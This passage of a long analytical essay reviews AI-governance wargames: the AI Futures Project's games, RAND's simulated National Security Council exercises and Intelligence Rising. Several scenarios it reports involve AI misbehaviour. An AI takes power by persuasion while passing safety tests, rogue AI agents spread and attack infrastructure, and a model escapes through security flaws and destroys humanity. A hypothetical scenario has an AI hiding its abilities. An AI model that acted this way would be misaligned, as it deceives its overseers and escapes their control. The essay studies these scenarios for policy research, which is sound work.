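| What it can offer its rival | A share of a future that China would otherwise probably lose | Very little that Washington wants |
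| Result | The pause works and humans win easily | The AIs win easily |

Kwa attributes the difference to what each side could expect if talks failed. The United States has more computing power and international influence. When it offers a deal, it gives up a race it would probably have won, so China gains from almost any terms that guarantee it a share of the future. In the game with the cautious US executive, even economic partners such as Brazil would not support China's counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China proposes a pause, a US government that doesn't worry about AI takeover sees no reason to accept. Kwa thinks China would be in a difficult position even if it were ahead on safety and put all its resources into catching up on computing power.

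Kokotajlo agreed that China's position was difficult, but thought its players could have been bolder, especially by pushing hard for a deal early on. He would like to run the game again to see whether China can win that way. China would have to move fast, because the game started about nine months before superintelligence. If each turn covers one to three months, China has three to nine turns to build a coalition, make an offer and get an answer.

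These are only two games, one of each kind. Even if humans won half of all games regardless of which country was cautious, a pair of games would come out this way a quarter of the time. The games may also have differed in their players, the AI's goals and the facilitator's rulings. Because players were told to play the United States realistically, the result also depended partly on how they thought the US government would act. People who expect an American president to refuse a Chinese offer, as the President does in *AI 2027*, will tend to play one who refuses.

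The bargaining argument is more convincing than the score because a reader can check it without having attended the exercise. Its weak point is its assumption about what Washington wants. If the US government came to fear a takeover, it would also want a pause, and China's agreement to stop would then be valuable to it. A cautious China might therefore do better to spend its few turns persuading Americans of the danger than building more data centres.

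### Advisers, missiles and system prompts

The AI in "Optimal China" sought power within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI would have avoided anyway. A President who asked whether the model had passed its tests would have heard, truthfully, that it had.

The AI took control largely by persuasion, when it was very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. Once AIs were capable enough, every important player needed an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs used any conflict between humans to advance their own goals. An AI could become dangerous this way while following its rules and accepting correction, because the people it advised gradually rewrote the rules to match its values. Kwa isn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as the game's, but thinks developers should perhaps take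 extra care to stop them from unduly influencing users.

Taking over a company did not settle who controlled its AI either. The players used OpenAI's published rules for its models as a guide, so the AIs put principles such as human rights first and the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before it starts work, second. When a power struggle broke out inside an American company, it mattered who was physically at the computers and writing that prompt. In his own game, Mowshowitz similarly lost a struggle over a newly merged American AI project on a roll of the dice, and had to continue as Elon Musk. A government that merges the companies to slow them down could find that the person running the merged project has different goals.

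One reader of Kwa's account thought the game had too few separate AIs, since identical copies of a model can have different instructions and therefore different goals. Someone involved in the game replied that thousands or millions of factions existed, but the five largest held roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The AIs available to the general public made little difference, though they might have mattered more if the leading systems had paused.

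At one point, conventional missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan, the largest source of new AI chips, even more valuable. If a month of Taiwanese production normally adds 5% to the world's stock of computing power, it would add 25% to what remained after strikes destroyed four-fifths of that stock. A government that bombs data centres to gain time may therefore give both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan's chip factories.

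## RAND's exercises with a simulated National Security Council

Mowshowitz wanted more people with government experience to play the AI Futures Project's games. RAND has brought some such people into a shorter, simpler exercise. In its Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence) series, current and former officials, analysts and outside experts play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet secretaries and agency heads who meet in a crisis to agree on advice for the President.

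RAND calls its platform for these exercises Infinite Potential and gives most of its reports on them the same title. In the *Infinite Potential* report on the Robot Insurgency scenario, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why RAND rehearses crises. They think AGI's effects could be so large, and are so hard to foresee, that the government is unlikely to manage them mainly through policies made in advance. They think it is more likely to react to particular incidents, which it can at least prepare for. In his comparison with COVID-19, Aschenbrenner also assumes that the government will respond late.

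### How a session works

A session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about a crisis. They ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend a course of action to the President. In the second turn, the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps. They then look back at their first recommendations. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it.

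Players defend the interests of the department they represent, but they don't have to imitate its current head. RAND sets each scenario 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that technology and world politics have not changed significantly, apart from the changes described in the scenario.

Unlike in the AI Futures Project's games and Intelligence Rising, nobody in RAND's exercises plays China, the AI company or the AI itself. RAND also writes both turns beforehand, so the players' first recommendation cannot change the second turn. They get the same briefing a week later whether they recommend bombing a data centre or doing nothing. The exercises can therefore show what advice a group would give, but not whether a president would take it or whether it would work.

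According to RAND's Girven, by October 2025 the team had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 or 14 players each time. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations on its web page.

Five of RAND's reports cover six of the scenarios:

| Scenario | Runs | Crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
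| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a crash programme to build AGI, and an American company says it already has AGI |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A deadly cyberattack turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | China gains an advantage in AI for cyber operations |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus designed with AI escapes and causes a pandemic |
| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 in total | AI disrupts the economy and puts people out of work |

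These also add up to 52 runs, by coincidence. If RAND has run at least 200 simulations, the five reports describe at most about a quarter of them.

### Two Moonshots: a Chinese plan and an American claim

The *Infinite Potential* report on Two Moonshots (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to the decision in *AI 2027*. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support, saying its system has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI.

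Both pieces of news are hard to check. The first is only a plan, and a government that spends $200 billion may still miss its deadline. The second comes from a company that wants help from the people it is informing. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a similar interest, but the fictional officials mostly accept what it tells them. The players in Two Moonshots saw that they had to judge the technical claims for themselves. They wanted the government to build its own understanding of American and foreign frontier AI, and to set up a framework for working with the companies before the technology became more powerful.

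Players also debated what was holding the companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. All of these measures would speed the companies up, and they are based on the idea that AI progress depends on money, electricity and data, which a government can supply. If AI systems were already doing most of the research, the measures would speed up a process that might not need this help.

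The players disagreed about whether falling behind China or threats to humanity posed the greater danger. Those more worried about China recommended holding back its progress or accelerating America's. Those who stressed the safety risks were ready to give up some advantage over China to reach an entente, a working understanding between rivals, for humanity's long-term security. So some players argued for the sort of bargain that the White House turns down in *AI 2027*. RAND's notetakers concentrate on the issues players raise, not on counting supporters of each option, so it is hard to know how often such an argument would prevail.

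### Belief in a first-mover advantage

According to Predd and colleagues, how aggressively players wanted to respond depended heavily on whether they thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever built it first. Those who thought so wanted a more aggressive response and took more seriously the options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable, including in a crisis. The government would have had to bypass its traditional procedures to carry out the response they wanted.

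If the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, the second may never recover, so a hasty mistake looks less harmful than a delay. China's programme has a 12-month deadline, so three months of ordinary deliberation would use up a quarter of the time. A player who thinks the second country will soon catch up has no such deadline and can check the company's claim, consult allies and avoid steps that might provoke Beijing.

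But such a government would skip the steps most likely to reveal that it is wrong. Normally, lower-ranking officials work through a problem before cabinet members discuss it, and agencies challenge one another's evidence. Those officials might find that the company had set its own threshold for AGI, or that the lead would last months rather than decades. The players recognised that they didn't know whether a first-mover advantage would last, and wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly. If it had an assessment ready before a crisis, it could move fast without guessing.

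The players' definitions of AGI affected their sense of urgency too. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require an AI to match people at every intellectual task, while others focus on how quickly it could surpass them. An official who uses the second kind of definition will take the company's announcement as a warning that superintelligence is close, while a colleague who uses the first might take it to mean only that the company has a very good product. They could disagree about how much time the President has without noticing that they mean different things by AGI.

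Before the reports came out, RAND's Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI "might enable a significant first-mover advantage" if a decisive "wonder weapon" suddenly emerged (The Washington Times, 2025). RAND analysts often fill seats in these exercises, so some players probably knew the argument beforehand. This makes the appearance of the belief in the sessions weaker evidence that officials in general would hold it, though the belief may still be correct.

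History is only a rough guide to whether an advantage would last. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union but did not gain permanent dominance from it. An AI that improved its successors, unlike a bomb, might widen a lead.

It is also unclear how much the belief causes the aggression, because RAND did not assign beliefs to players at random. Someone who already favours confronting China may find the idea of a first-mover advantage convincing because it supports that policy. But players gave the advantage as a reason for their recommendations, and the reason makes sense, so the belief probably contributes to the aggression.

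A government might race even if it did not believe in a first-mover advantage. RAND has also modelled the race to AGI using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. It found that incentives will keep favouring faster development until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks, meaning that each side knows the other knows the danger. RAND acknowledges that the model is simpler than the real race. But the result suggests that changing one official's mind about first-mover advantage would not be enough if the official still expected China to race.

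### Robot Insurgency: an attack with no known author

Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise respond to a huge cyberattack that has already killed people, rather than to forecasts. The attack has taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, there is disruption across the country, and other countries report similar attacks. The government cannot tell who is responsible. The options include military action to deter or defeat any state that seems to be involved, and shutting down digital systems to contain any AI agents and limit the economic damage.

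A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. The third group had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The fourth consisted entirely of officials, three of them current or former principals. Any agreement that Smith and colleagues report across all four sessions is therefore among people with very different experience.

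In the first turn, every group argued about who was behind the attack, because the answer determined what to do about China:

| Suspected attacker | What players thought it would require | China's place in the response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and acting first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Desired member |
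| A rogue AI | Rapid cooperation to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading | Necessary partner |

The players saw that these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan and ask it for close technical cooperation in the same week. A wrong guess in the first turn could therefore do lasting harm. If the United States wrongly blamed China and moved its fleet, a week later it would have to ask for help from a Chinese government that was preparing for war.

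Players also leaned towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive, when they did not know whether more attacks were coming. Some Two Moonshots players wanted better information when they were unsure about a first-mover advantage, whereas players in this exercise wanted to act before they had it, perhaps because people had already died.

Participants found some measures that would help regardless of who was responsible. The government could strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications. It could also isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. It could take these steps without accusing anyone, so it could start before it had finished its investigation.

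The players doubted that the government could carry out a shutdown, however. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors as a rough guide. Many of the machines would be imported, so the government would need help from foreign manufacturers as well as American ones. Some players wanted physical off switches, since an attacker who controlled a machine might block a command sent over the network. In the two sessions that worked backwards from the crisis, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

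### When the threat is an AI

After the second briefing, players in all four sessions agreed they needed international cooperation, including with China. They wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up before any crisis so that both sides would already be familiar with the danger. In Two Moonshots, an understanding with China appealed mainly to players who already stressed safety. The Robot Insurgency players did not have to agree on how likely a rogue AI was, because they could all see it.

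Players still feared China, and they also asked for ways to deter it and other states from exploiting the crisis while the United States was busy with the cyberattack. Washington would then be asking Beijing for help while threatening it. Great powers have often done both, but this would be hard to explain to Beijing over a phone line the AI might have compromised.

In one session, players pointed out that the AI had probably got into much of the world's telecommunications, and they wanted secure communications that did not depend on existing networks. Players in all the sessions wanted backups for critical infrastructure and wanted to attack the AI. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons. The participants in Ottawa also considered such weapons, despite the mass starvation that would follow.

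Players in two sessions discussed what to tell the public. Some thought the government might have to ask civilians to destroy machines that could be dangerous. Others replied that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. They did not settle the question.

In every session, at least some players wanted a plan for quickly developing and deploying AI to defend against attacks by AI. None of the capabilities and plans that players asked for was a halt to AI development. Defensive AI is a reasonable response to an opponent that works at machine speed, but it means an AI disaster could give officials a new reason to speed up development, even after they had stopped seeing China as the main enemy. They would need to trust the new AI, and an agency under attack would have little time to test it.

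Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread this far. Players in the AI Futures Project's game in Washington reached a similar judgment. This agreement partly reflects how the organisers wrote the scenarios, since RAND chose an AI that was already everywhere. A rogue AI that officials discovered in one data centre might be both convincing and containable.

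### A virus, a cyber advantage and lost jobs

In Cyber Surprise, China has an actual advantage, whereas in Two Moonshots it has only an ambitious plan. The difference matters for the decision whether to race, because an official who already sees the United States as behind has no lead to give up for the sake of safety and can present almost any acceleration as catching up. The crisis still concerns what another country can do with AI, not how fast American companies are automating their research.

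RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on Viral Uplift (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions on biological weapons with a larger group of 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

Players disagreed about whether AI makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They also debated when an attack should bring retaliation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the top capability.

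That choice makes sense regardless of one's views on AI, because it also helps against natural outbreaks. It also avoids a confrontation with AI companies. Europe makes a similar choice in the Centre for Future Generations' Take-off scenario. The American players represented a government with far more power over the companies than Europe has, but they also gave first priority to detecting the damage.

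The largest set of reported games is about the economy. In their *Infinite Potential* report, Sytsma and colleagues (2026) draw on 26 sessions of *Economic Crisis* and *Business and Civil Society*, held between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could rapidly displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm safety nets. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

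Officials would learn of job losses from unemployment figures, employers and angry voters, so no company could keep them secret for long. But job losses are a late and unreliable sign of automated AI research. A model that a company uses only for its own research, as OpenBrain does, puts nobody outside the company out of work. And an ordinary AI product could replace many office workers without doing much AI research.

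### Automated research is missing

None of the six scenarios has players respond to automated AI research. They face a foreign programme, a cyberattack, a pandemic or an economic crisis. Two Moonshots comes closest, because a system that counted as AGI could presumably do AI research. But its players learn that the system has crossed a performance threshold, not that AI is designing its successors or that progress has become ten times as fast. RAND had nine scenarios by October 2025, so an unpublished one may cover this.

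As a result, the exercises provide little evidence about how officials would react to the news that the White House gets in *AI 2027*. At that briefing, nobody has died and no rival has announced anything, so the officials have to decide whether they face an emergency at all. RAND's players know from the opening briefing that they are in a crisis, so they are probably more ready to act than real officials who receive a chart of research speed during an ordinary workday.

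The external crises also push players away from a slowdown at home, which looks like surrender when China is the threat and too late when a rogue AI has already escaped. The case for a slowdown is strongest before either crisis, when a domestic company is accelerating and its safety tests are ambiguous. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* faces its choice in that situation.

When the players in Robot Insurgency return after a week, the AI has spread, but they have no reason to think it has become much smarter. By contrast, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress in a week with Agent-4. The instruction to assume that technology has not changed significantly in 12 to 18 months also fits poorly with recent measurements. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, AI systems would by then be handling tasks about 10 to 32 times as long as today's. The assumption keeps a two-hour discussion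 manageable, but it leaves out the rapid progress that makes an intelligence explosion hard to govern.

RAND could quite easily fit automated research into its format. In the first turn, a company could report a threefold speed-up in research and ask for protection against spies. In the second, the speed-up could reach tenfold, and a leaked memo could suggest that the AI had hidden some of its abilities. The players would then have to choose between racing, taking control and slowing down, without an attack to make the choice easier.

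### Who has the information

RAND's European exercises deal more directly with a government's dependence on an AI company. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe organised them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

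In this scenario, criminals launch large-scale cyberattacks using FlowGPT, an AI model from a company that the government has publicly backed and funded. To act against the company, ministers would have to turn against a national asset and admit that they had failed to govern it properly. They also have no trustworthy way to measure the model's risks, so they rely on what the developer chooses to tell them. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards, so any influence ministers had over the first company no longer helps.

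The officials spent time debating whether they had a national crisis or a routine problem, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand. The participants in Ottawa had also asked for this. A threshold for automated AI research would be harder to apply than one for cyberattacks, because victims report attacks but only the company can see how fast its own research is moving. The European officials suggested using public funding and contracts to obtain more information from developers. This would work best on companies that need the government's money, and the richest companies may not need it.

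In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) consider what others could do if governments act too slowly. The paper draws on interviews, a review of earlier research, and observations from five RAND exercises. It notes that private companies do most frontier research and that much of AI's impact falls outside direct state control. Developers could give staff a formal route for raising concerns and write down their case that a system is safe. Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business.

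A formal route for raising concerns at OpenBrain would have helped only if it led outside the company, because the executives had already read the safety team's memo. Insurers and customers would also have little influence over a model that the company used only internally.

### The limits RAND acknowledges

Girven describes the purpose of the series as "not prediction but preparedness." Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view of the issues that policymakers might face, and stress that AGI is still hypothetical and that experts disagree about what it is. They argue that games suit this subject because they help researchers find out which factors matter when nobody yet knows how the parts of a problem relate. This uncertainty is a good reason to run the games, but it also means that a capability on the players' list may turn out to be useless or impossible to build.

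RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency and its options between runs to sharpen the discussion. It plans to look for trends once it has run a scenario enough times, and to compare results across scenarios. Until then, differences between groups could reflect the players, the changes to the scenario, or how the facilitator led the discussion.

RAND wanted a broad range of participants, not a representative sample of the government. It first invited officials whose offices dealt with AI, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by invitees or RAND's own experts. Some players had little technical knowledge, which is realistic. But a real Principals Committee includes people who would not have accepted the invitation, and who might be more sceptical of the company's claims or slower to see the danger.

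Several of the series' donors, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn, also fund work on AI risk. RAND says donors do not influence its findings or recommendations. The choice of scenarios still affects the results more than any later analysis can, because players briefed on rogue AI will ask for defences against it.

Smith and colleagues propose rerunning Robot Insurgency with some of the missing capabilities, such as a way to trace the attack quickly or a ready-made plan for players to criticise. If groups that could trace the attack no longer considered mobilising against China, that would be better evidence that players responded aggressively because they didn't know where the attack came from. RAND could also test the first-mover belief by telling some Two Moonshots groups that the advantage would last for decades and others that it would last for months.

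## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of a race between states and companies

In Intelligence Rising, the players cause the crises themselves by competing to build powerful AI over about a decade of game time, whereas RAND presents players with crises written in advance. Two teams play the US and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies, usually Alphabet or Microsoft for the United States and Tencent or Baidu for China. A government that wants to slow AI development has to persuade three other teams that are trying to win.

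Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), conceived the game after a 2017 visit to Oxford, where he joined a three-person role-play about AI that, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well." He developed it with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, and the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen it since 2022.

### How a game works

A session lasts about four hours, and each turn covers two years. The players' briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, allows each team two actions a turn, at least one of them public. A team might pass a law, hire researchers, hack a rival or move troops. Each team also assigns its AI researchers to projects on a technology tree, a chart on which each advance makes later ones possible. Some of these projects improve safety, but researchers assigned to them can't work on making AI more capable.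 The facilitator rolls dice to decide whether actions succeed.

The last stage of the tree is radically transformative AI. The designers compare its effects on society with those of farming or the steam engine. A team wins by building it safely, or by holding a three-point lead over every other team in military power, cyber power, soft power or budget for a full turn. Everyone loses if a team builds transformative AI without enough safety work, or if global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, falls to zero.

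Often, several teams reach transformative AI on the final turn. The facilitator then rolls separately for the safety of each system, and a single unsafe one means a bad ending for everyone. If three teams each had an 80% chance of building a safe system, all three systems would be safe only about half the time. A race can therefore be very dangerous even when every competitor is fairly careful.

The closest thing to a decision point comes just before a team deploys transformative AI, when the facilitator usually asks whether the team wants to delay. This choice comes later than the one in *AI 2027*, where officials have to respond to the automation of research. That story's whole intelligence explosion would fit inside one two-year turn, so Intelligence Rising shows little about how a government would handle it month by month.

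### Where the findings come from

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of the game. It covers 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. One or more of Gruetzemacher, Avin and Fox ran each game. Their co-author Alexander Saeri, who had run none, reminded each facilitator of his own games and asked him what policymakers needed to know, which patterns kept recurring, and how his views had changed. Each facilitator listed his answers alone, then the three sorted them into groups together.

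The findings are therefore the judgements of three people, not counts. The facilitators had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also designed the game and regularly exchanged lessons from it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. The study openly acknowledges these problems, and it does give rough frequencies for some events:

| Event | How often it happened |
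| --- | --- |
| A team delayed deploying transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern | Never, although facilitators offered the choice in almost all games |
| At least one team championed AI safety | Almost every game |
| Governments raced through companies that they supported | Most games |
| Governments raced each other directly | A large minority of games |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly for computing power | About a third of the most recent games |
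| Teams agreed to slow down or to build transformative AI jointly | A few games, with defections common |
| A team used nuclear weapons | A few games |

Most players knew more about AI than the general public does. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The groups that booked sessions included AI companies, think tanks, insurers and university courses, but the study lists no government department among them. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, and eight were fully remote. The games are therefore better evidence of what people who study AI expect governments to do than of what officials would do.

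Some evidence supports role-play as a forecasting method. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites research in which both experts and novices were bad at predicting decisions in conflicts when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted with one another predicted the real decisions much better. Researchers could check those predictions against past conflicts, but nobody can yet do that for a race to transformative AI.

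### Governments that act late

In most games, the companies advance faster than the governments can plan. Some government players are still working on misinformation, data rules and autonomous weapons while the companies are already trying to automate large numbers of jobs or build transformative AI. Teams that take strong action on safety early sometimes turn to other goals later, and the facilitators suspect it might take an accident to make them focus on safety again.

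The designers built part of this result into the game by setting rules under which companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments regulated or prepared early. Government players were free to act early, but they seldom did, even though many knew the subject well.

The limit of two actions a turn probably makes governments look slower than they are, since a real government can do more than two things in two years. The designers wanted the limit to make players choose what to pay attention to. Before a presidential election, an American team may spend its whole turn trying to win it. Mowshowitz saw something similar in the AI Futures Project's game, where the President was too busy with geopolitics to answer a company's warning.

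The facilitator rolls dice every second turn to decide the American election. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupts cooperation on AI, because the new team abandons earlier agreements and other countries stop trusting the United States. They also found that even American players had trouble switching from one party's president to the other's. The disruption may therefore reflect the players' ideas about Republicans more than what a Republican president would do.

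In 2023 the designers added a menu of policies for governing advanced AI, based on recent research. The study leaves out the games that used the menu, but comparing them with the games it covers could help explain why government players acted slowly. If players with the menu acted earlier, those without it were probably slow because they lacked ideas. If they were just as slow, competition and limited attention would be more likely explanations.

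Governments also have trouble finding out what the companies are doing. Teams can keep research secret, and American companies act without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones do. Companies from both countries spend time telling governments, including the rival government, that AI safety is important. But as transformative AI gets close, they tend to ignore safety until the last moment or try to get governments to pay for it. So the companies a government relies on for warnings will probably cut corners on safety later.

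### From national blocs to national projects

Players usually form an American bloc and a Chinese bloc without being told to. The Chinese government and company teams often spend most of the game at the same table, planning their moves together. The American government has to persuade its companies to cooperate, often by offering incentives such as lighter regulation or money for developing autonomous weapons.

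Midway through a game, the American teams may set up a joint safety organisation or a public-private partnership to develop AI. Towards the end, China often nationalises its company outright. The United States seldom does, and it very rarely uses the Defense Production Act, which the President uses in *AI 2027* to take computing power from OpenBrain's rivals. By then, the companies are rich and influential enough to avoid such measures.

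The facilitators also make nationalisation harder for the American team, which may have to pass one dice check for opposition in Congress and another for the company's lawsuits. This is a reasonable view of American politics, but it means the difference between the two countries is partly built into the rules.

Nationalising AI companies can lead to restraint or to faster racing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think it is the best solution to the coordination problem, especially alongside an international agreement, and gives players their greatest chance of winning. A government that controls its companies can promise a rival that they will stop. But because companies do most of the research, a government often has to nationalise them before it can race another government directly. In one example from the study, China nationalises Baidu and gains a decisive advantage in cyber power.

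An American partnership gives the government much less control. The government uses its military to protect the company, but the company often keeps the final decision about deploying transformative AI, so the President cannot order it to wait.

In the early free-form games, the designers also tried teams other than the leading states and companies. Players without advanced AI research or direct authority over it had very few useful moves and rarely affected the outcome. Europe is in a similar position in most of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. The later version has no such teams, so it cannot test the more hopeful idea that neutral countries could provide inspectors both sides trust.

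### Promises to slow down

When the players portray American and Chinese leaders more realistically, the race often ends in a negotiation, but the teams usually have too little time to reach a deal that satisfies both sides. Even when they sign an agreement, a defection often leads to cyberattacks or fighting in the last minutes of the game.

After a treaty, the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the teams have put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team that does substantial AI research chooses to cheat. For example, Microsoft might sign a treaty that forbids it to advance AI capabilities until the necessary safety research is complete, then keep advancing them in secret.

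The format partly encourages cheating. Directly inviting players to cheat reminds them that they can, and a team that cheats on the last turn has little time to be punished for it. But a real government might also expect no later punishment if it thought transformative AI would put it permanently ahead. The games therefore give a good reason to set up verification long before the final stage, though they are a poor guide to how often real governments would cheat.

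Caution works better earlier in the game. No team delayed deployment at the end, but some games included a pause before anyone had reached human-level AI, which gave players time to check that their systems were safe. The facilitators say these pauses often prevented a catastrophe but were "perhaps less realistic." A team that has nearly finished is probably the least likely to stop, because it has already spent most of what the race requires and is close to winning.

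Games go best when governments recognise the problem early, build trust over years, and agree on treaties with strict checks. In the facilitators' experience, good outcomes almost always require coordination. A single team that champions safety helps but cannot secure a good ending alone. Even when everyone obeys a treaty, the outcome usually still depends on a roll for safety, because the treaty gives alignment researchers time but cannot guarantee that they succeed.

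### Taiwan and the danger of war

When China takes Taiwan's chip factories in the game, American companies progress much more slowly than before, and China may gain computing power if it can restart production. The facilitators regard Taiwan as important but not decisive, because losing the factories slows AI development without stopping it and the American response makes the world less stable.

The side in second place often caused more trouble than the leader near the end. In quite a few games, it attacked to keep the leader from finishing, usually through cyber operations. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events across all the games, and it often surprised the victims. One bloc frequently led in AI while the other led in cyber power, so a theft on the last turn could reverse who was ahead.

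Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of sabotage will deter countries from racing. In these games the leaders raced anyway, and the attacks led to anything from escalation to hurried negotiations. The players lacked the agreed warnings and inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, so the games are stronger evidence against relying on an unspoken threat than against the full plan.

All three facilitators became much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They had seen that the runner-up was likely to feel justified in attacking, because a rival's transformative AI could threaten its existence as an independent state. They also found that fighting never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres, led to the loss of researchers and safety work, and gave everyone a reason to rush.

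They now think that an agreement to respect the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments is critical when one AI system is likely to dominate. Such an agreement would give the losing side less reason to start a war. But the winner could break its promise, so the agreement might have to be built into the AI itself. Rivals would then need to inspect each other's AI projects, which are among their most secret, to check that it was.

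The facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if Western countries kept their independence. They still prefer Western values but consider such a victory far better than a global catastrophe. In their games, the Chinese government takes safety at least as seriously as the American one, but most players came from Europe and the United States and felt less comfortable playing Chinese roles. Kokotajlo, by contrast, thinks China's real leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously.

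They also came to think that giving governments and developers more information, or lobbying them, would not be enough unless their incentives changed too. The games support this, since the people playing companies often understand the danger and explain it to others before taking the risk themselves.

### A session in Paris

In August 2025, TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* described a game in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, when the story had reached 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher, who was moderating, told the players that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

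By then each side was racing because it feared what the other would do with human-level AI. Further breakthroughs put such systems within reach by 2027, but no team spent anything on safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher warned that a disaster was only a matter of time and that the teams would have a chance if they worked together, but they kept racing. In 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model began improving itself, escaped through security flaws it had found, and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology.

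The American team probably meant the export ban to gain time, but it did not use that time for safety. The Chinese team now had a new reason to see the race as a struggle for survival. The players also ignored a clear warning from the person who would decide what happened next, a kind of warning real officials would never get.

The extinction itself is much weaker evidence. TIME notes that the game's rules assume very powerful AI is coming soon and is probably dangerous. The moderators wanted to convey urgency more than to predict the future, and Gruetzemacher hoped players would leave with a visceral sense of how quickly things could go wrong.

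The US government has run its own exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process for the arrival of human-level AI. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, among others, met in the White House Situation Room and played possible American and Chinese moves against each other. Sullivan came to think the government had to take the possibility of dramatic misalignment extremely seriously. The details are classified, and he would not say how the exercises ended.

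## Which events push the fictional governments toward racing or pausing

Fictional officials often get the same news and do opposite things with it. The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | How officials learn | Trigger event | Perceived lead | Who decides | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Company briefings, then a newspaper | Leaked memo about Agent-4 | Two months over China | Committee of executives and officials, 6–4 | Keeps using Agent-4 |
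| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same | The same | The same | The same, 6–4 the other way | Restricts Agent-4, but races again four months later |
| Veld's 2026 rewrite | Government tests and a leak | The leaked memo, months after four hospital deaths | Ahead of China, with a second American company a month behind the first | President | Shuts down Agent-4 and relies on the second company's model |
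| *AI 2040* | Products, public debate and incidents | Repeated frightening incidents | Ahead of China, but not by enough to stop alone | President | Verified slowdown with China |
| Decentralised Mayhem | Attacks that everyone can see | Wave of AI-driven hacking | Officials doubt that AI gives a decisive military edge | Governments of the US, EU and China | Ban on publishing large models; development continues |
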